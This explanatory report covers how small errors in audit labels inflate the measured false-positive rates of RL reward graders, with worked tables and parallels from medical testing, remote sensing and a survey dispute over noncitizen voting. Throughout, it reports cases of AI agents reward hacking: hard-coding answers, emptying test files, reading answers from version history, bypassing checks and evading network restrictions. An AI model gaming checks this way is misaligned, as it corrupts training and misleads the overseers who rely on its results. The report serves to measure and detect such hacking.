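# How small errors in audit labels swamp the rare false positives of reward graders

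## What an audit of a reward grader measures

Reinforcement learning has an AI model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a score called the reward, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For models that write code or solve mathematics problems, the reward often comes from a grader (also called a verifier), which is a program or a second model that passes or fails the finished output. Graders make mistakes, and developers measure those mistakes with an audit. They take a sample of outputs, have a more careful judge label each one as good (deserving reward) or bad, and compare the labels with the grader's verdicts. But the judge makes mistakes too. When bad outputs are rare, mislabeling a few percent of outputs can produce most of the grader errors that the audit seems to find.

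### How a verdict becomes reward

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a typical case, a collection of programming tasks called SWE-Gym. The model reads a description of a software problem and writes a patch. The grader is a set of tests that the model cannot see, and the patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

A common algorithm for turning these ones and zeros into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of it. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for every output:

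advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a variant that leaves out the division, which makes the arithmetic easy to do by hand.

Suppose the model writes eight patches for one task. Two are good, five are broken, and one is a hack that doesn't do the task but might pass the tests. If the grader passes only the two good patches, the average score is 0.25, so each good patch gets +0.75 and the hack gets −0.25. If the grader also passes the hack, the average rises to 0.375 and all three passing patches get +0.625. The update then reinforces the hack as strongly as it reinforces each good patch.

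Wrongly failing a good patch does less damage than passing a bad one. If the grader catches the hack but fails one of the good patches, that patch gets −0.125 and the other good patch gets +0.875, so the round still favours correct work. Even if the grader fails all eight, every score equals the average and the group has no effect. Passing a bad output does more damage because the model can repeat it. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, and that a model can learn to trigger an error that depends on some feature of the output. In several of those studies, this led training to stall or collapse.

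### One table, several rates

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 outputs and, for now, that its labels are perfect. Of these outputs, 9,900 are good and 100 are bad. All 100 are hacked outputs, meaning bad outputs that exploit a weakness in the grader or the task. The grader passes 5 of the bad outputs and 9,405 of the good ones.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 5 | 95 | 100 |
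| Truly good | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,410 | 590 | 10,000 |

Four quantities describe the table:

- Prevalence, π, is the share of audited outputs that are truly bad: 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of truly bad outputs that the grader passes: 5 ÷ 100 = 5%.
- The true-positive rate, t, is the share of truly good outputs that the grader passes: 9,405 ÷ 9,900 = 95%.
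- The bad share of rewarded outputs, q, is the share of passed outputs that are truly bad: 5 ÷ 9,410, or about 0.05%.

The numerator of both f and q is the same five outputs, but the two rates differ by a factor of nearly 100. Dividing the five by all 10,000 outputs gives a third rate, 0.05%, which is close to q only because this grader passes almost everything. Anyone who quotes a "false-positive rate" therefore has to name its denominator.

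The link between f and q runs through prevalence:

q = πf ÷ (πf + (1 − π)t)

With f at 5% and t at 95%, q is about 0.05% when the prevalence is 1% and 5% when the prevalence is 50%. The change in prevalence increases q about a hundredfold, even though the grader is the same.

Published figures use both denominators. Rad and colleagues, like Gupta and Joshi, define the false-positive rate as the probability of reward given an incorrect output, which is f. Zhang and colleagues found that 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct passing patches in their audit were wrong, which is a q. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, report an "integrity gap", the share of an agent's passes that it did not earn, which is also a q. They judged 3,810 passing runs and no failing ones. Counts like this leave out the hacks that the grader caught, so they can't be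 used to calculate f, however carefully the judges read.

The SWE-Gym figure shows how much this matters. The untrained model passes about half of its attempts on those tasks. If the figure for distinct patches also holds for attempts, about 13 of every 100 attempts are wrong and rewarded. If every failed attempt is also wrong, f is 13 out of 63, or about 21%. If half of the failed attempts are correct, f is 13 out of 38, or about 34%. We would have to audit the failed patches to know which estimate is closer.

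### Honest failures and hacked outputs

Most bad outputs in training are ordinary mistakes, such as misunderstanding the task, running out of time or writing a bug. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) uses three small scripted cases to show why a score can't be used to tell an honest failure from a hack. An agent must match six orders against delivery records, and its visible score is the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In the first case, the agent works through all six, gets two quantities wrong, omits the evidence for one entry and marks everything complete. In the second, it does three orders and marks all six complete. In the third, it does three and deletes the rest from the list. In all three cases, the visible score is perfect but only half the work is done correctly.

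Kezendirane separated the hacked cases from the honest one by undoing the suspected manipulation in the final record and recomputing the score. The score fell to one half in both hacked cases and stayed perfect in the honest one, where there was nothing to undo. This method classifies only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Luo and colleagues count an unearned pass as a hack only if there is evidence of a mechanism, of intent and of relevance to the grade. Two careful auditors can therefore count different numbers of hacked outputs in the same runs.

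Honest failures usually far outnumber hacks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the proportions, although it is an evaluation and no model trained on it. It tested AI agents on 20 very long programming tasks, in 1,300 attempts. No combination of model and software solved more than 30% of the tasks, and in 10.2% of attempts the agent submitted a clear bypass of the checks. An auditor who counted every failed attempt as bad would find a prevalence above 70%, while one who counted only the bypasses would find about 10%.

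Hacks can be much rarer than that. The web page *Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data in about 0.05% of training episodes. But some hacks are more common. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents read the answer from a project's version history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5% before the system's developers blocked this. The 1% in the main example is an assumption, and a reader with a leaky training environment should use a larger number.

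The main example also leaves out honest failures. Suppose we add 10,000 of them and the grader passes 1%, or 100 outputs. If the auditor counts every bad output, prevalence rises from 1% to 50.5%, and the false-positive rate becomes 105 out of 10,100, or about 1%. That figure is correct, but an auditor who published it alone would hide that the grader passes hacks five times as often as honest failures.

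Hacks are worth tracking even when they make up a small share of the total. *SimHack* (2026), which presents a way to predict reward hacking before training begins, describes an environment where wrong code was common among outputs that passed only the example tests, and hard-coded answers were much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate training. One hard-coded solution returned stored answers for three inputs and zero for everything else.

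Prevalence can also be an artefact of how the auditor picked the sample. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives an example from medicine. Researchers studied how well three classic symptoms point to a spinal epidural abscess, a dangerous infection near the spinal cord, in 63 patients with the disease and 126 without. Five of the first group and one of the second had all three symptoms, so the researchers reported that 5 of 6 such patients, or 83%, have an abscess. But one third of the patients in the study had the disease only because the researchers had matched each case with two emergency patients who had spine pain but no abscess. If the true share among similar patients were 1 in 100, the same symptoms would mean about a 9% chance of an abscess.

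An audit stocked with planted hacks can also measure f and t, but its q depends on the mix of samples the auditor chose, so it is weak evidence about q in training. Sampling by verdict, as in the study by Luo and colleagues, can give q but not f.

### The gold label and its two errors

In a real audit, the auditor scores the grader against a gold label, which is the audit's own verdict on an output. The auditor treats this label as the truth because the actual truth isn't available. The label may come from a person reading the code, a larger set of tests, another model, or a mixture of these. It can be wrong in two ways.

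A label false alarm is a good output whose gold label is "bad", for example because an auditor mistook an unusual but correct solution for a trick. The rate a is the share of truly good outputs labeled bad. A label miss is a bad output whose gold label is "good", and the rate m is the share of truly bad outputs labeled good. Like f and t, a and m have different denominators.

Auditors can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models both judged it incorrect and a script then exposed the fault by running it. That rule should keep false alarms low. They acknowledge that it also misses incomplete fixes and any wrong patch for which nobody could write such a script. It therefore probably misses many wrong patches. The audit by Desai and colleagues also cannot detect a bypass that leaves no trace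 in the record, and they treat the 10.2% as a lower bound.

The main example sets both a and m at 2%. The audit therefore labels 198 of the 9,900 good outputs as bad and misses 2 of the 100 bad ones, so false alarms outnumber real hacks almost two to one. If these errors don't depend on the grader's verdict, the measured false-positive rate (the share of outputs labelled bad that the grader passed) is about 65% instead of 5%.

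Label error is nondifferential when, among outputs with the same true status, the error rate is the same whether the grader passed or failed them. Suppose an auditor never sees the grader's verdicts and judges every output correctly, but hits the wrong key twice in every hundred entries. These slips are as frequent on outputs the grader passed as on outputs it failed. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, lists typing slips among the sources of error in reference data of all kinds.

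Label error is differential when, among outputs of the same true quality, its rate differs between those the grader passed and those it failed. This can happen when the auditor sees the grader's verdict and gives a doubtful output the benefit of the doubt because it passed. Suppose this auditor misses 2 of the 5 bad outputs that the grader passed and none of the 95 that it failed. The overall miss rate m is still 2%, as in the main example, but it is 40% among the bad outputs the grader passed and zero among those it failed.

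Kohn and colleagues describe a medical version. In a study of a blood test for heart failure, two cardiologists decided which patients had the condition. They did not know the blood test results, but they had each patient's chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which mostly shows that the cardiologists had relied on it.

A hack subtle enough to get past the grader may get past the auditor for the same reason, so hiding the grader's verdict from the auditor does not guarantee nondifferential error. Kohn and colleagues consider such correlated errors more common in medicine than independent ones. According to Foody, independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated ones make it look better.

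### The same quantities in medical terms

Most of the theory of imperfect labels comes from medical testing, where researchers compare a new test with a reference test that they treat as the gold standard. The theory applies exactly to reward graders once we define a positive result. In this report, a bad output corresponds to the disease and a fail from the grader corresponds to a positive test, since both results indicate a problem.

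| Audit of a grader | Medical testing | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output | Patient with the disease | 100 outputs |
| Grader's fail | Positive test | 590 outputs |
| π | Prevalence | 1% |
| f | 1 − sensitivity of the test | 5% |
| t | Specificity of the test | 95% |
| 1 − q, the grader's precision | Negative predictive value | 99.95% |
| Gold label | Reference test | |
| a | 1 − specificity of the reference test | 2% |
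| m | 1 − sensitivity of the reference test | 2% |

Sensitivity is the probability that a patient with the disease tests positive, and specificity is the probability that a patient without it tests negative. The grader detects 95 of the 100 bad outputs, so its sensitivity is 95% and f, the share it misses, is 5%. Nondifferential error corresponds to what Kohn and colleagues call errors that are independent conditional on true disease status.

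The words "positive" and "negative" swap meanings in this translation. A grader's false positive is a bad output that passes. It corresponds to a sick patient whom the test declares healthy, which doctors call a false negative. Doctors' false-positive rate is one minus specificity, which for a grader is the share of good outputs that it fails, 1 − t. That share is also 5% in the main example, so a reader who confuses the two vocabularies will get the right number and may not notice the mistake until t changes.

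## Label errors that are independent of the grader's verdict

Random label errors don't cancel out, even when they are independent of the grader's verdict, because good and bad outputs are rarely equally common. In the main example there are 99 good outputs for every bad one, so a 2% error rate adds far more good outputs to the set labeled bad than it removes bad ones. The auditor then calculates the grader's false-positive rate on a set that is mostly good outputs. The grader correctly passes most of them, but the audit counts each of those passes as a false positive.

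### The mixture formula

The outputs that the auditor labels bad come from two sources. As shares of everything in the audit, they are:

- truly bad outputs that the auditor recognised, π(1 − m)
- good outputs that the auditor mislabelled, (1 − π)a

Let w be the share of outputs labelled bad that are truly bad:

w = π(1 − m) ÷ [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a]

The next step needs the assumption that label error is nondifferential. If the auditor's misses have nothing to do with the grader's verdicts, the bad outputs that the auditor did catch are a fair sample of all bad outputs, and the grader passes a share f of them. In the same way, the mislabelled good outputs are a fair sample of all good outputs, and the grader passes a share t. The measured rate is the weighted average of the two:

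measured false-positive rate = w·f + (1 − w)·t

Subtracting f gives the size of the error:

overstatement = (1 − w)(t − f)

A grader is informative if it passes good outputs more often than bad ones (t > f). For such a grader, the overstatement is positive whenever the "bad" pile contains even one mislabelled good output, so these errors never make the grader look better than it is. If a grader passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, t equals f, and mixing them doesn't change the measured rate.

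As bad outputs become rarer, w shrinks towards zero and the measured rate approaches t, the rate at which the grader passes good outputs. In that limit, the auditor reports t as the false-positive rate, so a grader that correctly passes more good outputs appears to have a higher false-positive rate.

### The main example in counts

Splitting the outputs in the main example by gold label and by the grader's verdict, and rounding to whole outputs, gives this table.

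| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad, labelled bad | 5 | 93 | 98 |
| Truly good, labelled bad | 188 | 10 | 198 |
| **All labelled bad** | **193** | **103** | **296** |
| Truly bad, labelled good | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Truly good, labelled good | 9,217 | 485 | 9,702 |
| **All labelled good** | **9,217** | **487** | **9,704** |

The measured false-positive rate is 193 ÷ 296, or 65%, while the true rate is 5%. Of the 193 apparent false positives, 188 are good outputs that the grader correctly passed.

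A grader that caught every hack would do hardly any better in this audit. It would still pass the 188 mislabelled good outputs, so its measured false-positive rate would be 64%. The measured true-positive rate doesn't reveal the label errors either, because it is 9,217 ÷ 9,704, or 95%, which matches the grader's actual rate.

The bad share of rewarded outputs, q, goes wrong too. The grader passes 9,410 outputs, of which 5 are truly bad and 193 carry a "bad" label, so q appears to be 2.05% when it is really about 0.05%. The formula for q is simpler than the one for f:

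measured q = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a

When q is tiny, this is close to q + a. Two of the 2.05 percentage points come from the auditor's false alarms, so the auditor would flag 2% of rewarded outputs even if none were bad.

Unlike f, q can also come out too low. This happens when the true q is above a ÷ (a + m), because misses then outnumber false alarms among the rewarded outputs. If a and m are equal, the threshold is 50%, which few graders reach. But if an auditor falsely flags 0.5% of good outputs and misses 30% of bad ones, the threshold is only 1.6%. Zhang and colleagues used a strict rule of this type for the SWE-Gym patches, so their figure of 26.1% for wrong patches is more likely to be too low than too high.

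### When spurious false positives outnumber real ones

Now keep the same grader and the same auditor, and change only how many of the 10,000 outputs are bad.

| Prevalence | Labelled bad | Truly bad share of these (w) | Real false positives | Spurious false positives | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 98% | 245 | 95 | 7% |
| 10% | 1,160 | 84% | 49 | 171 | 19% |
| 1% | 296 | 33% | 5 | 188 | 65% |
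| 0.1% | 210 | 5% | 0.5 | 190 | 91% |

The true rate is 5% in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the number of real false positives falls by a factor of 500, while the number of spurious ones doubles and then levels off just below 200. By the last row, the measured rate is close to its limit of 95%.

Unlike q, f doesn't change with the mix of outputs when the labels are perfect. Imperfect labels remove this advantage, so two teams could audit the same grader equally carefully and report values of f of 7% and 65% only because one team's sample had more bad outputs.

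Dividing the spurious false positives by the real ones gives

spurious ÷ real = (1 − π)ta ÷ [πf(1 − m)]

This is easier to read as three factors multiplied together:

(1 − π)/π × t/f × a/(1 − m)

The first factor is the number of good outputs for each bad one, which is 99 in the main example. The second is how many times more often the grader passes a good output than a bad one, which is 19. The third depends only on the auditor and is about 0.02. The product of the three is 38.

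When bad outputs are rare and the grader passes nearly all good ones, the ratio is roughly a ÷ (πf). Here πf is the share of all audited outputs that are real false positives, which is 0.05% in the main example. Most of the false positives in an audit are therefore real only if the auditor's false-alarm rate is below that share, and a rate of 2% is 40 times that share.

Either of the first two factors can inflate the measured rate without the other. Suppose half the outputs are bad, but the grader passes only 0.1% of them, or 5 out of 5,000. The auditor mislabels 100 of the 5,000 good outputs as bad, and the grader passes 95 of those. Together with the 5 bad outputs, that makes the measured rate 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2%, which is 20 times the true rate even though the audit is balanced. Improving the grader further would barely lower the measured rate, because the 95 mislabeled outputs alone keep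 it at 1.9%.

An auditor therefore can't solve the problem just by adding more bad outputs to the sample. The larger audit from the previous section added 10,000 honest failures to the main example and had a true false-positive rate of about 1%. With 2% label errors, the auditor would label 10,096 of the 20,000 outputs as bad and find that the grader had passed 291 of them. The measured rate would be 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and 188 of the 291 would be the same mislabelled good outputs as before.

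### Why false alarms matter more than misses

Of the two label errors, only false alarms distort f. A label miss removes a bad output from the "bad" pile. Under nondifferential error, the chance of a miss doesn't depend on the grader's verdict, so the pass rate among the remaining bad outputs stays the same. A label false alarm adds a good output to the pile, and the grader passes good outputs 95% of the time.

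The table below gives the measured false-positive rate at 1% prevalence for different combinations of the two. The true rate is again 5%.

| | a = 0 | a = 0.1% | a = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 5% | 13% | 65% |
| m = 2% | 5% | 13% | 65% |
| m = 50% | 5% | 20% | 77% |

An auditor who misses half of the bad outputs but never labels a good one as bad still estimates the grader's false positive rate correctly on average, though from 50 bad outputs instead of 100. An auditor who catches every bad output but mislabels one good output in a thousand reports a rate of 13%. When an auditor makes both kinds of error, the misses make the estimate somewhat worse, because fewer truly bad outputs remain to dilute the mislabelled good ones.

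To keep the measured rate below 10% in the main example, the auditor's false-alarm rate a must be under about 0.06%. The auditor can mislabel at most five of the 9,900 good outputs, since a sixth error would push the measured rate just over 10%. Audit labels rarely come close to that accuracy.

The pattern reverses when good outputs are rare. Suppose 99% of the outputs are bad, as might happen on tasks so hard that the model almost always fails. The auditor then labels 296 outputs as good, of which 198 are really bad. The measured false-positive rate is still accurate at 5%, but label misses lower the measured true-positive rate from 95% to 35%.

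*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) explains this reversal. As healthy patients become rarer, more of the cases where two tests agree that a patient is healthy come from both tests misreading a sick patient. That requires two unlikely errors at once, so there are far fewer apparent agreements than an accurate test should produce. The paper's example uses real brain-wave recordings of patients in an altered mental state at two Brooklyn emergency departments, where abnormal recordings were common. Specialists read each recording once with the patient's details and once without, and the reading with the details served as the reference.

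Omurtag and Fenton then estimated the accuracy of the second reading under different assumptions about errors in the first. If the first reading missed 2% of abnormal recordings and raised false alarms on 2% of normal ones, the estimated specificity of the second was 68%. Raising the assumed misses to 10% increased that estimate to 81%, while raising the assumed false alarms to 10% instead increased it only to 70%. An auditor therefore needs to identify the rare class first, then look for label errors that wrongly add items to it.

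### Results from medicine and remote sensing

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived the same algebra for diagnostic tests after encountering the problem in a brain-scan study of dementia with Lewy bodies. The researchers in that study had compared the scan with diagnostic criteria that, in an earlier validation, missed 17% of true cases and wrongly included 5% of other patients. Sherwin found that the equations matched earlier ones by Gart and Buck and by Staquet and colleagues.

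Sherwin's numerical example shows that the effect doesn't need an extremely rare disease. About 45 of 110 hypothetical patients have the disease. The reference test misses 10% of the sick patients and labels 15% of the healthy ones sick. A new test that actually misses 9% of the sick patients appears to miss 24%. The group labeled sick contains about 40 sick patients and 10 healthy ones, and the new test's correct negative results for most of those 10 count as misses.

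In *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) calculated the exact gap between apparent and true sensitivity when the errors of the two tests are independent. In a grader audit, this gap is (1 − w)(t − f), the same overstatement as above. They conclude that any useful test looks less sensitive than it is unless the reference test makes no false alarms. They also show that when the errors are not independent, the gap has an extra term, which can be positive or negative and may outweigh the first.

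The most detailed simulations come from remote sensing, where researchers compare a computer's classification of satellite images with labels from experts or field visits. Foody simulated scoring a classifier that correctly identifies 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones against three sets of reference labels, with error rates of 2%, 10% and 18%. He varied the prevalence of positive cases from 1% to 99% and ran each simulation twice, once with label errors independent of the classifier's errors and once with the kind of correlated errors that make a classifier look better than it is.

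In one of the independent runs there are 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive, and the reference labels are wrong 10% of the time. The steps are the same as in a grader audit:

1. The reference labels 90 of the 100 positive cases as positive, and also 90 of the 900 negative cases.
2. The classifier flags 80% of the first 90, which is 72 cases.
3. It flags 20% of the second 90, which is 18 cases.
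4. Its apparent recall (the share of positive cases that it finds) is therefore 90 ÷ 180, or 50%, instead of 80%.

For a grader, this corresponds to a false-positive rate of 20% that appears to be 50%. The apparent specificity, which corresponds to t, is 79% instead of 80%. As in the main example, nearly all of the distortion is in the rate for the rare class. The auditor also estimates the prevalence at 18% instead of 10%.

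The most accurate labels in Foody's simulations have a 2% error rate, the same as in the main example. Even with these labels, at 1% prevalence, a classifier with a true recall of 80% would have an apparent recall of about 40% under the mixture formula. With the 18% labels, its apparent recall would be 23%, and Foody reports that the apparent prevalence would be more than 18 times the true value.

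Foody also tested summary scores, which have the same problem because they are calculated from the distorted rates. Some researchers recommend Youden's J, which for a grader is t − f, because it doesn't depend on prevalence when the labels are perfect. With independent label errors, J was too low at every prevalence, and furthest off at the extremes. In the main example, J falls from 90 percentage points to 30. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the table, dropped close to zero for a classifier that most people would call good.

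A follow-up article, *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), gives an example close to the theoretical limit, using a classifier that is right 85% of the time on both classes. As the positive class became very rare, the classifier's apparent recall fell from 85% to 15%. The formula predicts this drop because almost all the cases labelled positive were by then negative, and the classifier flags 15% of negative cases.

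The independent errors in both articles come from simulations that were designed to make them independent of the grader's verdict. The simulations confirm the arithmetic and show how large the effect can be, but we can't learn from them whether errors in a real audit are also independent.

### The dispute over noncitizen voters

A dispute in American political science shows the same problem with real data and a much smaller error rate. In *Do Non-Citizens Vote in U.S. Elections?*, Richman, Chattha and Earnest (2014) used an internet survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, to study voting by noncitizens, which is illegal in almost all US elections. Of the 32,800 respondents in 2008, 339 said they were not citizens. Of these, 38 (11.3%) said they had voted, had a vote in the official records, or both. Both were true of only 5 (1.5%). The paper concluded that noncitizens had cast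 enough votes to change the results of some elections.

Noncitizens correspond to the bad outputs in a grader audit, the answer to the citizenship question to the gold label, and voting to passing the grader. A citizen who ticks the wrong box is a label false alarm. Citizens make up 99% of the sample and most of them vote, so even a few wrong ticks add voters to the group labeled as noncitizens.

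This argument appears in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, a 2015 reply by Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner. Two of them directed the survey, and the third was a colleague at the polling firm YouGov. They start with an imaginary survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 noncitizens. If 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong box, about 19 of them will be counted as noncitizens. If 70% of citizens vote, 13 of those 19 will be voters. The survey will then show about 2.5% of noncitizens voting even if no actual noncitizen voted.

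The 0.1% figure came from the survey itself, whose panel answered the citizenship question in both 2010 and 2012. Of those who said in 2010 that they were citizens, 99.9% said so again in 2012, and 20 changed their answer to noncitizen. At that rate, about 32 of the 339 self-described noncitizens in the 2008 sample would have been citizens. The label false-alarm rate in the main example is 20 times higher than that 0.1%.

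Ansolabehere and colleagues then looked at the 85 people who had said both times that they were not citizens. None of them had a recorded vote in 2010. One had a recorded vote in 2012, but she had told the survey twice that she wasn't registered, so they attributed this to a faulty match with the voting records. They concluded that the likely share of noncitizens who vote is zero.

Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017) pointed out in *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample* that this conclusion goes too far. If 1.3% of noncitizens voted, a sample of 85 would still contain no voters about a third of the time.

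Their other objection concerns the false-alarm rate. By 2017 they had a third round of answers from the same panel. Among 9,430 people who had twice said they were citizens, only 4 (0.04%) said in 2014 that they were not. Noncitizens were much less consistent. Of 26 people who said in both 2012 and 2014 that they were not citizens, 3 had said in 2010 that they were. If that pattern holds, many of the changed answers in the panel came from noncitizens who sometimes claim to be citizens, and these label misses don't create spurious noncitizen voters.

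The two error rates lead to opposite conclusions about the 2012 survey, in which 32 self-described noncitizens had a recorded vote. Richman and colleagues compared this with about 45,000 respondents whom the survey had matched to voter files, 81% of whom had voted. At their error rate, we should expect about 15 citizens with a recorded vote to say by mistake that they were noncitizens, and they put the chance of 32 or more at 0.017%. At an error rate of 0.1%, we should expect about 37, so citizens' mistakes could account for all 32 cases.

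However, the lower rate is based on the answers of four people. A 95% confidence interval around 4 in 9,430 runs from about 0.01% to 0.11%, which includes the rate that Richman and colleagues reject. Their probability of 0.017% should carry little weight because it treats the 0.04% rate as if it were known exactly.

Other evidence counts against the idea that all the apparent noncitizen voters were citizens who ticked the wrong box. Citizens who make that mistake should vote about as often as other citizens. But of the 20 people who switched from citizen to noncitizen, only 3 had a recorded vote in 2010, when the 70% rate implies about 14. Either many of the 20 really were noncitizens, or citizens who tick the wrong box seldom vote. In the second case, the label error would depend on voting, and the simple formula would predict too many spurious voters. The 32 apparent voters in 2012 also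 had views unlike those of most citizens. Only 22% wanted more border patrols, compared with 57% of citizens and 31% of all self-described noncitizens.

The survey therefore supports neither the 11.3% nor the zero. To choose between them, researchers would need to know the error rate among citizens to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the 9,430 people who answered the same question three times were too few to measure it that precisely.

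## How often audit labels are wrong and how rare hacked outputs are

The dispute over noncitizen voters depended on error rates of 0.04% and 0.1%, for a question that people answer about themselves by ticking one box. Auditing an AI agent is harder, because a single run can contain a hundred steps of screenshots, commands and reasoning. When researchers have checked labels on such runs, they have usually found that at least 1% or 2% were wrong, and hacks can be rarer than that.

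### How often careful annotators disagree

Some of the best-documented human labels come from a benchmark of agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, described in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team labelled 1,128 runs as successes or failures. In the first pass, three of six graduate students independently judged each run, reading every screenshot and writing down a reason for each verdict. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers settled the other 282 by discussion rather than by vote. The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019. The whole process took about 800 hours.

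Sun and colleagues still found 18 wrong labels when they re-examined 373 candidates for a set of especially hard cases. That is 1.8% of the 1,019 runs, close to the 2% in the main example. It is a lower bound because nobody re-examined the other runs. They corrected the 18 labels but don't report how many were successes marked as failures, so we can't split the figure into a and m.

When two annotators give opposite verdicts on a run, exactly one of them is wrong, so the average annotator's error rate is at least half the rate at which pairs disagree. Pairs of OSReward annotators disagreed on 16.7% of runs, so the average annotator was wrong on at least 8.3%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because two annotators who misread a task in the same way will agree and both be wrong.

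The final label's error rate also differs from an individual's. If the three students made mistakes independently and at the same rate on every run, an individual error rate of 9.2% would produce the disagreement Sun and colleagues observed. A majority vote would then be wrong on 2.4% of runs, and all three students would be wrong together on fewer than one in a thousand. In practice, there are some runs that almost everyone mislabels, so unanimous mistakes are probably more common than that.

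The rate at which annotators agree can reveal little about how often their labels are wrong. One example is AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time, which means that the average annotator was wrong on at least 5.4% of runs. But when an expert on the Microsoft-led team re-checked 30 of the runs labelled as successes, 8 turned out to be failures in the expert's judgment. In one of these, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen one with a phone screenshot.

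Eight out of 30 is 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 44%. Some of the gap may arise because the expert used Microsoft's own guidelines for success. The expert also looked only at runs labelled as successes, so the re-check can reveal runs wrongly labelled as successes but not runs wrongly labelled as failures.

Those two datasets concern failed tasks in general. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) studied hacks specifically in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They asked a model to write coding conversations, some with a hack and some without, and three software engineers reviewed them. The conversations that passed became a benchmark called TRACE. The engineers accepted about 81% of the conversations, and rejected more of them when the type of hack was subjective. The rejected 19% were removed from the dataset, so that figure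 isn't the error rate of the benchmark's labels.

The engineers' Cohen's kappa was 0.776 on whether a conversation contained a hack. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. In a set with about as many hacked as clean conversations, a kappa of 0.776 corresponds to raw agreement of about 89%, similar to that in AgentRewardBench.

### Slips, hidden evidence and disputed definitions

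Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined label errors in more detail in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 short coding sessions from a small model, Qwen3-8B, using prompts that invited shortcuts, and had GPT-5.4 label most of the sessions as hacked or honest. A person outside the team then labelled 305 of them without seeing the existing labels. The two sets of labels differed on nine sessions.

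GPT-5.4 made a careless mistake in only two of the nine cases. Both times, it flagged a program for printing a constant that was the correct answer for every input. In five others, the program edited the test file, which GPT-5.4 counted as a shortcut and the human did not. In the last two, which were borderline, the code treated a visible example specially. These seven cases depend on what counts as a hack, so reading the code more carefully would not settle them.

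Other audits have the same difficulty. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which agents often tried to read an answer key that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as hacking but acknowledged that they may not really be cheating. Sun and colleagues fail an agent that gives a correct answer without confirming it on the computer. An auditor who cared only about the answer would call those labels false alarms.

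Errors from hidden evidence are harder to count, because the auditor never sees what would reveal the hack. Jiang and colleagues found some by checking their own procedure. At first they sent GPT-5.4 only the sessions that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and skipped those with almost no solution code. They then checked a random sample of 1,000 sessions that GPT-5.4 had not judged and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution.

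Judging the neglected groups in full added 8,413 hacks and brought the total to 34,273. The original screen had therefore missed about a quarter of the hacks (m = 25%). A second annotator reading the same selection would not have found them, because the selection did not include those sessions.

### Why a single error rate does not reveal a

The mixture formula needs *a*, the share of good outputs that the auditor labels bad. Studies more often report the error rate across all labels or among labels of one kind.

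The HackTrace audit shows how to get from one to the other. The overall disagreement was 3%. Among the 165 sessions labelled as hacks, the human disputed 7, and among the 140 labelled honest, 2. These rates still aren't a and m, because their denominators are labels and not true hacks or true honest sessions. To convert them, we need the full test set, which had 7,944 sessions labelled as hacks and 32,608 labelled honest. If the human was right each time and the sample's rates held throughout:

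- About 337 of the hack labels would be false alarms. There would be 32,479 truly honest sessions, so a would be 1.0%.
- About 466 of the honest labels would be misses. There would be 8,073 true hacks, so m would be 5.8%.

Counting only the two clear slips as errors reduces a to 0.3%. These figures are rough because they come from nine sessions and the researchers did not sample each category in proportion to its size.

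METR's MALT dataset of agent runs includes 8,229 that METR presumed benign without review. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would mean 494 runs with an undetected problem, such as hacking or giving up early. It had found and confirmed only 171 unprompted runs with such problems. If the 6% is right, METR's search missed about three quarters of the runs it was meant to find. These errors are all missed problems, not false alarms, so the 6% can't be used for the audit's false-alarm rate, *a*.

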